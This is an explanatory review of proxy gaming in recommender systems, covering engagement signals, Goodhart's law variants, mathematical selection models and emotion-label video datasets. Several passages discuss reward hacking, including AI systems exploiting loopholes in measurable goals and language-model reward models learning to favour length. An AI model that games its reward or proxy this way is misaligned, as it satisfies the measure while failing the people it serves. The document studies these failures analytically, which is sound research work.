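# Proxy gaming in recommender systems: engagement signals and emotion labels as ranking targets

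## Ranking targets and how they are gamed

A recommender system is software that chooses a few items to show a person, from far more than anyone could look at, and puts them in order. Recommenders arrange the feeds of Facebook, TikTok and X, the next videos on YouTube and the rows of films on the Netflix home page. The companies that run them want revenue, users who come back, and perhaps users whose lives are better for using the service. A program can't rank posts directly by these aims, because nobody can observe how much each post contributed to them. Engineers therefore give the program a ranking target, a quantity that it can predict for every item and sort by.

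A ranking target is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal. Most large platforms rely on engagement signals, which are logged actions such as clicks, likes, comments and time spent watching. Two alternatives are users' survey answers about an item and affective labels, in which people annotate the emotion an item expresses or evokes in the viewer. A system can score higher on any of these while serving the goal no better, or even worse. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses the term "proxy gaming" for cases where an AI system finds loopholes that satisfy the measurable goal but miss the intended one. The term can also describe people who exploit such loopholes.

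### From candidates to a ranked feed

Scoring every post for every user would take too long, so the system first uses a fast, rough method to cut the pool to a few hundred candidates. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes this step, called candidate generation, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A slower model trained on records of past behaviour then estimates the probability that the user will respond to each candidate in each of several ways. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products for each candidate and sorts the candidates by their totals.

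X (2026), the network formerly called Twitter, has published the skeleton of its version. Its model predicts fifteen actions, among them likes, replies, reposts, dwelling on a post, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is

Final score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

and blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, so that a post likely to provoke them sinks. Filters before and after this step remove duplicates, spam and posts from blocked accounts, and a further adjustment marks down repeated posts by one author. The weights themselves are harder to come by. A comment on the January 2026 code release, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, notes that they did not appear to be in it. Twitter did publish a set in 2023, though in a separate file, since its engineers changed them too often to keep them in the code, according to the Knight First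 Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

Invented numbers show how much hangs on them. Suppose that a feed has room for one more post and two candidates remain.

| | Photos from a friend's walk | Angry post about a bus lane |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a comment | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probability of a reshare | 0.01 | 0.02 |
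| Score if like = 1, comment = 2, reshare = 2 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Score if like = 1, comment = 5, reshare = 2 | 0.32 | 0.39 |

The walk post ranks first when a comment is worth two likes, and the bus lane post ranks first when a comment is worth five. The order flips once the comment weight passes 3.25. Both rows use the same posts, viewer and predictions, and differ only in how much a comment is assumed to be worth. No amount of data on who comments can settle that assumption, because it concerns the link between commenting and the goal.

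Survey answers and affective labels can be added to the same sum as engagement signals. An engineer can include a term for the probability that the user would call the post worth their time, or for the post's predicted pleasantness. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, treats predicting a survey response as no different in principle from predicting a reply or a like. The three kinds of target differ in how the predicted quantity relates to the user's good.

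### Choices, preferences and wellbeing

Platforms usually infer what users want from what they do, and economists call the result a revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) challenge this inference with the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host can't tell from the eating whether the guest loves chips or hopes someone will move the bowl out of reach. In their account, a person has an impulsive self, which takes the next chip or the next video, and a forward-looking self, which has some idea of how many would be enough. They treat the forward-looking self's wishes as the person's actual preferences. This is a substantive assumption, since somebody could insist that the impulse is a preference too, but it is a mild one for anybody who has regretted an evening of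 scrolling. The host wants to please the guest and still faces this problem, so even a platform that cares only about its users' happiness will face it if it treats behaviour as preference.

Wellbeing, or how well a person's life goes for that person, is a third thing. Someone may want, on calm reflection, to follow every report from a war, and feel worse each day for doing so. Whether that person is worse off depends on what wellbeing is, and philosophers disagree about that.

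Engagement signals reflect users' choices, though some choices are more deliberate than others. Following an author takes more intention than pausing over a photograph. Survey answers reflect stated preferences, or what users say they want when asked. A question such as "is this worth your time?" lets users answer with their longer-term interests in mind, but they may misremember or give the answer they would like to be true of them.

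Of the three kinds of target, affective labels come closest to targeting wellbeing when they record how a video makes viewers feel. For *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (2022), Mazeika, Tang and colleagues paid annotators to record which emotions short silent clips evoked in them and to rank clips by pleasantness, which the researchers treat as a measure of wellbeing. This approach assumes that pleasant feeling makes up a large part of wellbeing and that the annotators' feelings resemble those of a user they have never met. The researchers discourage using the labels in deployed systems because their annotators may not represent other cultures or any given individual. Labels for the emotion *expressed* in a video are less closely tied to wellbeing, since a weeping face on screen may leave the viewer moved, bored or amused.

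### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it to control events. The popular version is that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. Hendrycks and colleagues think this version is too simple, and it doesn't explain why the regularity breaks down. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

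**Regressional.** Suppose a measure equals the goal plus random noise. Items that score very high on the measure then tend to have both a high goal value and lucky noise, so their goal value is usually lower than the measure suggests. If goal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an item 4 points above average on the measure will on average be only 2 points above average on the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. In recommender systems, some of the videos with the longest watch times kept playing when nobody was watching. Similarly, if thousands of clips are each labelled for evoked joy by a dozen or so annotators, the top clip ranks first partly because of which annotators happened to label it.

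In the **extremal** variant, the relation between measure and goal holds over the ordinary range and changes outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can take. A user who watches for thirty minutes instead of ten has probably found something good, but one who watches for seven hours instead of six may be losing sleep. Emotion labels can fail in the same way. Annotators judge clips one at a time, but a ranker that maximises evoked amusement may serve three hundred amusing clips in a row, a sequence no annotator has rated. This variant is harder to foresee than the regressional one, where a statistician can estimate the noise and discount for it.

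**Causal** gaming can occur when a measure is correlated with a goal, but acting on the measure directly doesn't advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models: if informative answers tend to be both long and good, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting answers by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. Similarly, when a platform puts one-tap replies under every post, the comment count jumps but there is no more conversation than before. Emotion labels could be gamed in the same way. Clips that cheer people up often show smiling faces, so an editing tool that puts a smiling face on every thumbnail may raise the joy a video is predicted to evoke without changing the video.

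The last mechanism is **adversarial** and requires a second actor with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant connect it with Campbell's law, which says that the more a social indicator is used in decisions, the more it attracts corruption. They also connect it with the (possibly legendary) cobra bounty in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. Before 2012, YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate, and thumbnails turned into clickbait. Ranking by a label for evoked awe would give a seller of dubious supplements a reason to open each advertisement with three seconds of mountain sunrise.

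### Four parties who can game a target

The ranking algorithm games its target without any intention. A model that has learned which posts hold people's attention will rank those posts highly whether they are useful or infuriating, because the logged signal is the same. Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of advertisements that show earwax or toenail fungus. Hardly anybody clicks on any advertisement, so a disgusting picture that draws a click from one viewer in a thousand counts as a success, and the measure does not record the people who recoil. Advertisers have learned to exploit this, so the algorithm is only partly responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and assert that systems that maximise time on a platform often select enraging and addictive content, though how often they do is a contested empirical question.

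Creators adapt what they make, or copy, to whatever the ranking rewards. A 2019 internal Facebook analysis, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost material that had already drawn high engagement. Part of the reason is that copying takes less effort than making something new. According to a Center for AI Safety newsletter summarising a paper on why proxies fail across biology and economics, actions that raise only the proxy tend in practice to take less effort than actions that also serve the goal, and a complicated system offers more of these proxy-only actions.

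Users game a target when they send signals to manipulate the ranking, rather than using a control as intended, such as pressing "not interested" on a post that doesn't interest them. Reports lower a post's score on X, so a group that dislikes an author can coordinate its reports, and supporters can trade likes to raise the score. Cunningham and colleagues observe that a small fraction of users often accounts for most engagement and that both engagement and user controls can be gamed. Item surveys are harder to flood because they usually go to a random sample, so users can't choose to take them. Ordinary users can't game affective labels because annotators provide them, but the labels then depend a good deal on the annotators' care. Mazeika and colleagues required their annotators to pass a qualification test.

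Platform teams also have targets, which usually differ from the weights in the ranking formula. Cunningham and colleagues describe four levels: company-wide goals such as daily active users; team goals, which staff check over six to twelve months against a group of users without the new features; launch metrics, from experiments of one or two weeks; and the predictions inside the ranking function. A team that must show more clicks in a fortnight can get them by making the notification badge redder. It may do this in good faith, because a short experiment cannot show harm that develops slowly. Facebook once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, the parts of the formula that push down clickbait and pages made only to carry advertisements. After one month, that group saw about 0.4 per cent more posts than other users, so a team with a one-month deadline would have shipped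 the feed. After two years, the group was less active overall.

### Gaming and plain prediction error

Recommenders often mispredict what users will do. According to the Knight Institute essay, users on most platforms engage with fewer than one in a hundred recommended posts, and even on TikTok the rate is a little over five per cent, more because people are unpredictable than because of any defect in the software. If a model gives a post about a bus lane a 6 per cent chance of a comment and the true chance is 1 per cent, the model has made a prediction error. In a case of gaming, the 6 per cent is correct. The user comments and the system logs a success, but the user is no better off. More data and a better model reduce prediction error, but they can worsen gaming, since a model that predicts comments more accurately is also better at finding posts that people comment on and regret.

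Regressional Goodhart is a borderline case. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the term only names the error left over whenever two quantities correlate imperfectly, whereas Goodhart's law is about things going unexpectedly wrong. The post does concede that people tend to underestimate how much two well-correlated quantities diverge at high values. The objection seems right when the noise is normally distributed, because a harder search then still finds better items, though they improve less than their scores suggest.

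A bad target is not always a gamed one, either. A feed in alphabetical order would serve users poorly, and nobody would say that the alphabet had been gamed. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on reward hacking (the name for proxy gaming in machine learning), builds this into its definition. The proxy must first be a reasonable one, which tracks the goal under some reference policy, "policy" being the term for a rule that decides what to do, or here what to show. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which restates the test, the proxy is hackable if

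J(π\*) < J(π_ref)

where J is the true reward a policy earns, π\* is the policy that does best on the proxy and π_ref is the reference. For a recommender the reference might be last year's feed. If the feed that maximises comments leaves users worse off than last year's did, comments are hackable.

### What it would mean to resist gaming

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse et al., 2022) sets the strictest available standard: a proxy is unhackable if no policy change that raises its expected value can lower the expected true reward. The paper proves that across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, only trivial cases meet this standard, such as a reward that never varies. Non-trivial pairs of proxy and true reward do exist if the set of available policies is finite. *Correlated Proxies* rejects the standard as too restrictive. The standard is also useless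 for comparing clicks with surveys, because both fail it.

A target resists gaming to the extent that the goal keeps rising as optimisation pressure on the target rises. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the system selects or trains for high values of the target. It increases with the number of candidates the system searches, the weight the target carries, and the time creators have had to learn what ranks well. This graded standard is stricter than the test in *Correlated Proxies*. A feed that makes users better off up to a point, then steadily worse off, may still end above the reference and pass that test, although its target stopped resisting gaming at the peak.

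Suppose a measure is the sum of the goal and independent noise, both following bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the item with the highest score out of 10 gives an average score of about 2.2 and an average goal value of about 1.1. Choosing from 1,000 items gives about 4.6 and 2.3, so searching more widely still improves the goal value. This can fail if the noise has heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are far more common than under a bell curve. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), noise with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's produces a negative correlation between measure and goal among the top values. Selecting more strictly by the measure among those items then lowers the average goal value. The two targets could look equally good on a sample of ordinary items.

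A target resists gaming only within some range of pressure, for some period, and by particular parties. For example, random sampling may protect a survey from organised users but not from creators who study what earns a good answer. To check whether a target resists gaming, someone has to measure the goal in a way the ranking does not use. This is expensive and slow, and platforms need a proxy because measuring the goal this way for every item is difficult.

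## Mathematical models of ranking by a proxy

In a mathematical model, the modeller can give every item a true value, rank the items by a proxy and calculate how much value reaches the user, which nobody can do with a live feed. Ranking by the proxy can deliver most of the available value or do worse than a random feed, depending on what the modeller assumes about the gap between the proxy and true value. Engagement signals and emotion labels do not always satisfy the same assumptions.

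### The best of a thousand items

Call an item's value to the user V, the error X and the score M = V + X. As in the earlier bell-curve example, let V and X be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 items then has an average M of about 4.6 but an average V of about 2.3. Ranking by V directly would raise the top item's average V to about 3.2.

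When score and value follow bell curves, the winner's expected value is ρ times that of the best item available, where ρ is the correlation between score and value, here 0.71. With a correlation of 0.3, the winner's expected value would still be about 1.0. A poor proxy therefore loses much of the value the search could find, but searching more widely never lowers the winner's expected value.

Suppose one item in every thousand has an extra 10 points of error. If the score is watch time, such an item might be a video left playing overnight. The correlation over the whole catalogue falls only from 0.71 to 0.69, but the value of the top-ranked item changes a great deal. An analyst who checked only the correlation would see little sign of this change.

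| Items to choose from | Winner's value, ranking by value itself | Winner's value, bell-curve error | Winner's value, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.1 |

A pool of 100 items usually contains no such outlier. A pool of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one, which then ranks first however little it is worth. The slight recovery at 10,000 occurs because the pool contains about ten outliers, all with the same bonus, so the ranker can again pick the one with the highest score apart from the bonus. If errors can be of any size, larger pools keep turning up larger errors and there is no recovery.

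*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a paper about training language models, proves the limiting case. It assumes that value and error are independent, that value has a finite mean, and that the error is "subexponential", which roughly means that a huge sum of two errors is nearly always due to just one of them. It also assumes that the tail of value is sufficiently thinner than the tail of the error. Under these assumptions, as the required score t rises, E[V | M ≥ t] falls back to E[V], the average value of an item picked at random (zero in the worked example).

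*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and Lê-Nguyên Hoang, describes how the expected goal approaches that limit as selection becomes stricter. When the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, stricter selection first raises the expected goal, then lowers it sharply towards the unselected average. The paper calls this a strong Goodhart's law. In the weak version, which occurs when the error follows an exponential distribution, further selection stops helping but does no harm. The paper also gives a rough rule for thick-tailed errors: selecting a smaller share of items than √(ρ⁻² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal, may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that share is about half of the items. Recommenders select far less than 1 per cent of items, and even keeping the top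 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

Heavy-tailed errors don't always ruin a ranking. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when goal and error both follow power laws and the goal has the thicker tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top items approaches 1. If a few videos are extremely valuable to the people who see them, ranking by even a noisy proxy will tend to find those videos. Whether value is distributed this way is an empirical question, and platforms don't observe value.

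All these results assume that the error is independent of the goal, so an item that wins by luck is still no worse on average than a random one. Without independence, it can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet maximising the proxy drives the expected goal towards minus infinity. In their case, worse items have a thicker tail of errors, so the most extreme scores belong disproportionately to terrible items. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops independence and studies a case where the least valuable items have the largest errors. The goal then falls to its minimum as the proxy rises, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. An analyst therefore needs to know which items have the large errors, as well as how heavy the tail is.

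### Clicks and emotion labels in the selection model

In this model, two ranking targets can differ in their correlation with value, in the tails of their error distributions, and in who can deliberately introduce error.

Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that fast emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments because they are more frequent and more consistent across people. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore favour whatever provokes them. If so, engagement systematically overrates enraging and envy-inducing posts, and the independence assumption fails in a harmful direction. The paper is conceptual and proves no theorem about this. Its argument also applies to some extent to labels of evoked emotion, since an annotator who watches a clip once and writes down a feeling is also reporting a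 quick reaction. But a label at least distinguishes anger from joy, unlike a count of comments.

Emotion labels have a ceiling that some engagement signals lack, but this is a smaller advantage than it seems. An annotator can't go above the top of the scale, whereas watch time and reshares have no practical limit. (A click, being a yes or a no, also has a ceiling.) But the error is the score minus the value, so a clip with an ordinary high rating that badly harms some of its viewers has a huge error despite the ceiling on the rating. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue more generally that if a measure has no long tail, the upper tail of the error is essentially the lower tail of the goal. They call this part of their discussion speculative, since goal and error are then hardly independent.

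Labels seem less vulnerable to manufactured error than engagement counts, because outsiders can't add to them. However, no platform can pay people to label every upload, so it would train a model on the labelled clips and rank by the model's predictions, which creators can then try to manipulate. Fooling the model on one item in a thousand is enough to reproduce the last column of the table.

### What the target leaves out

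Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a proxy that perfectly measures some of the things people care about and omits the rest. In their notation, L attributes of the world matter to people, and the proxy depends on J of them, with J less than L.

Their example is a recommender whose utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. They represent limited attention and screen space by requiring the squares of the attributes to sum to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the target, because wellbeing is extremely hard to measure and diversity costs money to measure.

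Suppose the feed starts with revenue and engagement quality at 1 each and diversity and wellbeing at 7 each, a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement quality, the total first rises, because both started low, and reaches its maximum of 20 when all four are at 5. The system continues past this point because it can still raise its target, the sum of revenue and engagement quality, from 10 to about 14.1 by driving diversity and wellbeing to zero. The total is then also about 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same rise and fall for every pair of attributes the designers might have chosen.

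They prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually makes people arbitrarily badly off, whatever algorithm is used. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

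The result depends on the trade-off between attributes. They compete for the same limited attention, so more of one means less of another, which seems a fair description of a feed. The "arbitrarily badly off" part is less convincing for a recommender that picks from an existing catalogue, since there is a limit to how bad a feed made of existing posts can be.

The theorem also applies to proxies other than engagement. Pleasantness is one attribute among several, and a feed that maximises it will sacrifice accuracy, variety or whatever else the target omits. Adding a pleasantness label to a target made of clicks reduces the number of omitted attributes, but the theorem still applies as long as any remain.

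One of their remedies is to forbid the system from changing attributes omitted from the target, which is difficult when the list is long and partly unknown. Another is to keep revising the target so that it always contains the attributes that currently add the most utility for a given amount of the scarce resource. Every step is then an improvement, provided that each revision comes before the system has moved too far and that the system gives up an omitted attribute only in return for something in the target. A platform can easily revise engagement weights in this way, but emotion labels that annotators produced once are harder to revise, because the platform would have to go back to the annotators as the feed changed.

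### Users who drift and users who can't stop

The models so far treat the user as fixed, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a user whom the recommendations change. Each item is a number, which could represent how political a video is. The user has an intrinsic preference of 0.2 and after each item says whether the next should be higher or lower. The algorithm moves in the requested direction, in steps that shrink over time. But the user's answers depend on their current preference, which is a weighted average of the intrinsic preference and everything shown so far.

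To choose an algorithm, the designers test 100,000 initial step sizes on a simulated user whose intrinsic preference has a weight of 50. The real user's intrinsic preference has a weight of only 5, so the real user drifts far more easily. Test scores and real scores are strongly correlated (0.8) across the candidates, but the candidate with the best test score gets 61,099 in the test and only 986 with the real user. The best candidate for the real user would have scored 56,539.

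The collapse is that large partly because of the scoring rule. One item that exactly matches the current preference earns 100,000 points, more than any of these totals, so a total can depend mostly on a single near match. A less steep rule would probably produce a smaller fall, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang present the example as suggestive only. The collapse occurs because the designers misjudge how strongly recommendations shift the user. The gamed signal is a stated preference, and the user answers honestly throughout. Labels from an outside panel would break this particular loop, because the panel doesn't drift with the user.

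Kleinberg and colleagues hold preferences fixed and divide the user instead. Their forward-looking self is interested in a random number of items and then is done. It stays interested after each item with probability q, which they call the content's span. The impulsive self carries on past any given item with probability p, the content's "moreishness". Each item is worth v to the forward-looking self while its interest lasts and nothing afterwards, and each one uses up time worth W. The expected session length T and net utility S are

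E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

as long as the second expression is positive. If it would be negative, the user stays away. Take W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, so that the user wants five items on average.

| Moreishness p | Items consumed | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tunes its content for moreishness sees engagement grow steadily until the user quits without warning. Engagement peaks at 15 items, where the visit is worth nothing to the user. In a second version of the model, where more moreish content is also better, the visit is still worth nothing to the user at the peak. The platform can't infer a session's value from its length alone. A 14-item session is worth 1 here, but it would be worth 28 if its length came from span instead of moreishness (q of about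 0.93 and p of 0).

The authors prove that the best feed for engagement can differ from the best feed for the user in only two ways. It can be more moreish, or it can hold the user's interest for longer with content of lower value, such as a string of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximising engagement is close to optimal for the user. The authors suggest using surveys to find out which situation a platform is in. If reported satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish.

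The result assumes that users can decide whether to open the app but not when to close it. A user who could always leave at will would never be worse off for visiting. The effect of ranking by emotion labels depends largely on how the platform combines them. If it maximises average pleasantness per item, it is optimising something like v and gains nothing by keeping users after they lose interest. If it maximises total pleasantness per session, it again gains by keeping them past that point, because annotators rate each clip in isolation.

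### Tastes that few people share

A proxy can also fail because it records whether a user liked something but not how much. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) compares two recommenders that each show two items per visit. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone, apart from random variation. A niche item is worth −1 to most users and a large positive amount to a small fraction p of users, so that its average value is zero. The user picks the better item or neither, and any pick counts as one unit of engagement.

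When p is small enough, the policy that maximises engagement is to show only popular items forever. The alternative policy, PEAR, starts by showing one popular and one niche item, and switches to only popular items once the user's choices make a taste for niche items look less likely than it did at the start. If the platform weights each visit at 0.99 times the one before, PEAR loses 0.12 per cent of engagement and gains 53.4 per cent in utility. If the platform counts only the current visit, PEAR loses 10.6 per cent of engagement and gains 29.3 per cent in utility.

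Engagement rates explain the imbalance. Users who see two popular items already pick one on 84 per cent of visits, so finding a user's hidden passion can raise that user's engagement by at most 16 percentage points, and few users have such a passion. Trying a niche item on anyone else lowers engagement on that visit from 84 to 76 per cent, but when p is tiny, a single refusal normally ends the trial.

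The utility gain stays large because the model assumes that rarer tastes are more intense. A taste that one user in a hundred has is worth 99 to that user, and one that only one in a million has would be worth 999,999. The headline figure depends on this strong assumption. Besbes and colleagues also run simulations with a smoother spread of tastes and a recommender that doesn't know that spread in advance. Engagement and utility still conflict when few people like niche content and those few like it very much, and exploring again reduces engagement only slightly if the platform is patient.

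An emotion label would record intensity, which a click does not, but a label usually pools the reactions of a small panel. If one person in a hundred loves a kind of video, 89 per cent of twelve-person panels will contain nobody who does, and their average rating will be low. Ranking by the pooled label then recommends popular items to everyone, just as ranking by engagement does. PEAR avoids this by using each user's choices, which a platform that ranked by labels alone would discard.

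### Creators who respond

In the models above, the catalogue stays the same whatever the platform rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) instead lets creators choose how much quality and how many gaming tricks to put into each item. Both raise engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Quality pleases users and tricks annoy them, some users more than others, and no user consumes an item that gives them negative net utility. The platform shows each user the item with the highest engagement among those the user would consume. The creator of that item receives a payoff of 1.

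In equilibrium, creators who use more tricks, such as clickbait, also produce higher-quality work, because users would not otherwise put up with the tricks. Immorlica and colleagues find the same positive correlation in a Twitter dataset.

In the model, making tricks more expensive can lower the average quality of what users consume. This is partly because winning is worth 1, so no creator will spend more than 1. Creators can put that whole budget into quality if tricks are free, but only part of it if they also have to pay for tricks. The model therefore gives platforms a reason to doubt that making clickbait more expensive would be an improvement, at least while engagement still decides the ranking.

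Ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendation. If all users are equally tolerant, a creator competing for the slot keeps adding tricks, which take less effort than quality, until users are barely willing to consume the item and get almost no benefit from it. Random recommendation, which in this model also excludes items of negative utility, can't leave them worse off than that. Even realised engagement can be lower than if the platform ranked by quality, because creators make different items under the two rules. The comparison is a little unfair, since the authors acknowledge that a platform often can't identify quality in its data.

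These results assume that tricks are an easier way to gain engagement than quality, which is plausible. They also assume that users know what an item is worth to them before they consume it. That is an odd assumption about clickbait, which works on people who haven't yet seen the content behind the headline, and Immorlica and colleagues note that it is a simplification. If users learned an item's worth only afterwards, creators would need less quality for their tricks to work, and the link between quality and tricks would presumably weaken.

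The argument also applies to an affective label if some cheap trick raises the *predicted* label and makes the item worse. Staging the rescue of a puppy would be an example, if it costs less than filming something actually moving and viewers dislike having been fooled. Outrage, suspense and withheld information all raise engagement. A target of predicted joy would plausibly reward fewer of these tricks, but the theorems require only one that works.

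### Users who respond

Users can also distort the signal, sometimes without harming anyone. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) model people who interact with content they don't care for so that the system will recommend it to others. In their online survey of 100 users of recommendation platforms, 32 had interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence other people's feeds.

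The recommender in this model represents how much each user likes each item as a table, but stores only the table's strongest patterns, since learning the whole table would take too long. A pattern's strength is its singular value, which measures how much of the table it accounts for. Suppose 100 users like only item A and 4 others like only item B, with each like recorded as a 1. The two patterns have strengths of 10 and 2. If the system drops any pattern weaker than 3, it loses its information about B and recommends A to everyone, including the 4 users who have no interest in it.

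If 50 of the A fans rate B at 0.5, although they don't care about it, the weaker pattern rises to about 3.1 and the system keeps it. The 4 users then get B, and everybody else still gets A, which they rate higher, so nobody is worse off. Fedorova and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the false rating has to be large enough to get the niche taste over the threshold and smaller than any participant's rating of their own favourite.

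A larger campaign isn't necessarily better. If all 100 fans of A join in at 0.5, liking B becomes almost the same as liking A, so the weaker pattern falls to about 1.8 and the system drops it again. The general theorem accounts for this by subtracting a term that grows with the participants' enthusiasm for popular items.

The clean result assumes two groups with entirely separate tastes and a target item whose fans like nothing else, although the paper extends the theory to overlapping groups. It also tests the idea on data from the book site Goodreads, using a recommender built on a small language model. In the simulation, 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books promoted ten niche titles and their authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers could improve significantly, with very little effect on overall accuracy.

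This would ordinarily count as manipulation of a ranking signal, but in the model it improves the ranking. It also benefits a platform that cares only about engagement, because the false ratings count as engagement. The same mathematics applies to groups with hostile aims, and Fedorova and colleagues name bots and coordinated negative reviews as further uses of the model. If the labels came from hired annotators, neither kind of campaign could change the ratings, but the taste of the 4 fans of item B would be represented only if an annotator shared it.

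## Datasets that label videos with the emotions they evoke

Mazeika and colleagues created two of the largest collections of emotion labels for videos. In Video Cognitive Empathy (VCE), annotators report which emotions a clip evoked in them. In Video to Valence (V2V), they judge which of two clips is more pleasant.

Mazeika and colleagues propose emotion labels as an alternative to engagement, because content that provokes envy or anger can be very engaging even though constant exposure to it is unhealthy. In the supplement to their paper, they also call pleasure "the foremost intrinsic good" and propose basing economics on wellbeing instead of preferences. A reader can reject this hedonism and still want the labels, because clicks are a poor measure of how people feel.

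### How annotators labelled 61,046 silent clips

Student members of the team scraped the VCE clips from Reddit and Instagram sources that seemed likely to evoke emotion, such as the forums "aww", "IdiotsInCars" and "oddlysatisfying". They removed the sound so that viewers would respond to what a video depicts, and they screened out nudity. The clips average 14.1 seconds and total 239 hours.

The annotators were 400 workers, mainly from the United States, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. To qualify, they had to answer questions such as what a person might feel on seeing somebody stub a toe (empathic pain). In each task, a worker watched 15 clips at least once each. For each clip, the worker picked one or more of 27 emotions and used a slider from 1 to 10 to rate how strongly the clip evoked each one. The list of emotions comes from a 2017 study by the psychologists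 Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner, who collected people's reports of their feelings about 2,185 videos.

Each clip received 12 to 15 sets of answers, 13 on average. Because people respond differently to the same video, the team used the full spread of answers as the label and kept clips on which workers disagreed. Workers earned 35 cents for a task of 15 clips, so fully labelling one clip cost about 30 cents in wages. Watching 15 clips takes three and a half minutes, so even a worker who answered instantly would have earned only about six dollars an hour. The team banned workers who clicked at random, but paying by the task still rewarded workers for rushing.

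### The more pleasant of two clips

V2V reuses 26,670 of the VCE clips. Workers saw the clips in pairs and said which was more pleasant and whether the difference was strong or slight. Six workers first judged each pair. If they disagreed substantially, the team dropped the pair. Otherwise three more workers judged it, and the team kept it only if at least eight of the nine agreed. This left 11,038 pairs for training models and 4,947 comparisons for testing them.

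Nine workers choosing at random would agree this closely about 4 per cent of the time, so the rule excludes most random answers. It also excludes many real but moderate preferences. If 80 per cent of people find one clip more pleasant and each worker reports their own taste, the pair has at most a 44 per cent chance of passing.

A model then learns to give each clip x a score f(x) that agrees with the surviving judgments. For clips i and j, the training loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is

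p = σ(f(x_j) − f(x_i)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability that annotators found clip j more pleasant, and y is 1 if they did and 0 otherwise. If clip j scores 1 point higher than clip i, p is 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if the annotators found j more pleasant and 1.31 if they chose i. With a gap of 3 points, p rises to 0.95 and the loss for a wrong prediction is 3.05.

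The 73 per cent is the predicted probability that the panel would prefer clip j. It doesn't mean that 73 per cent of viewers would prefer it, because the training data contain only pairs on which nearly all the workers agreed.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every clip would change nothing. The scale therefore has no fixed zero, and a score doesn't show whether a clip is pleasant or only less unpleasant than the alternatives. A recommender can order a feed without this information, but would need it to judge when the user would be better off closing the app.

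### What models could predict in 2022

| Test | Random guessing | Simple rule | Best video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name one of a clip's top three emotions (VCE) | 11.1% | 35.7% (always "amusement") | 68.9% |
| Pick the more pleasant of two clips (V2V) | 50% | 51% (human "joy" labels alone) | 86.7% |
| Put three or four clips in the right order (V2V) | 17% | – | 44.6% |

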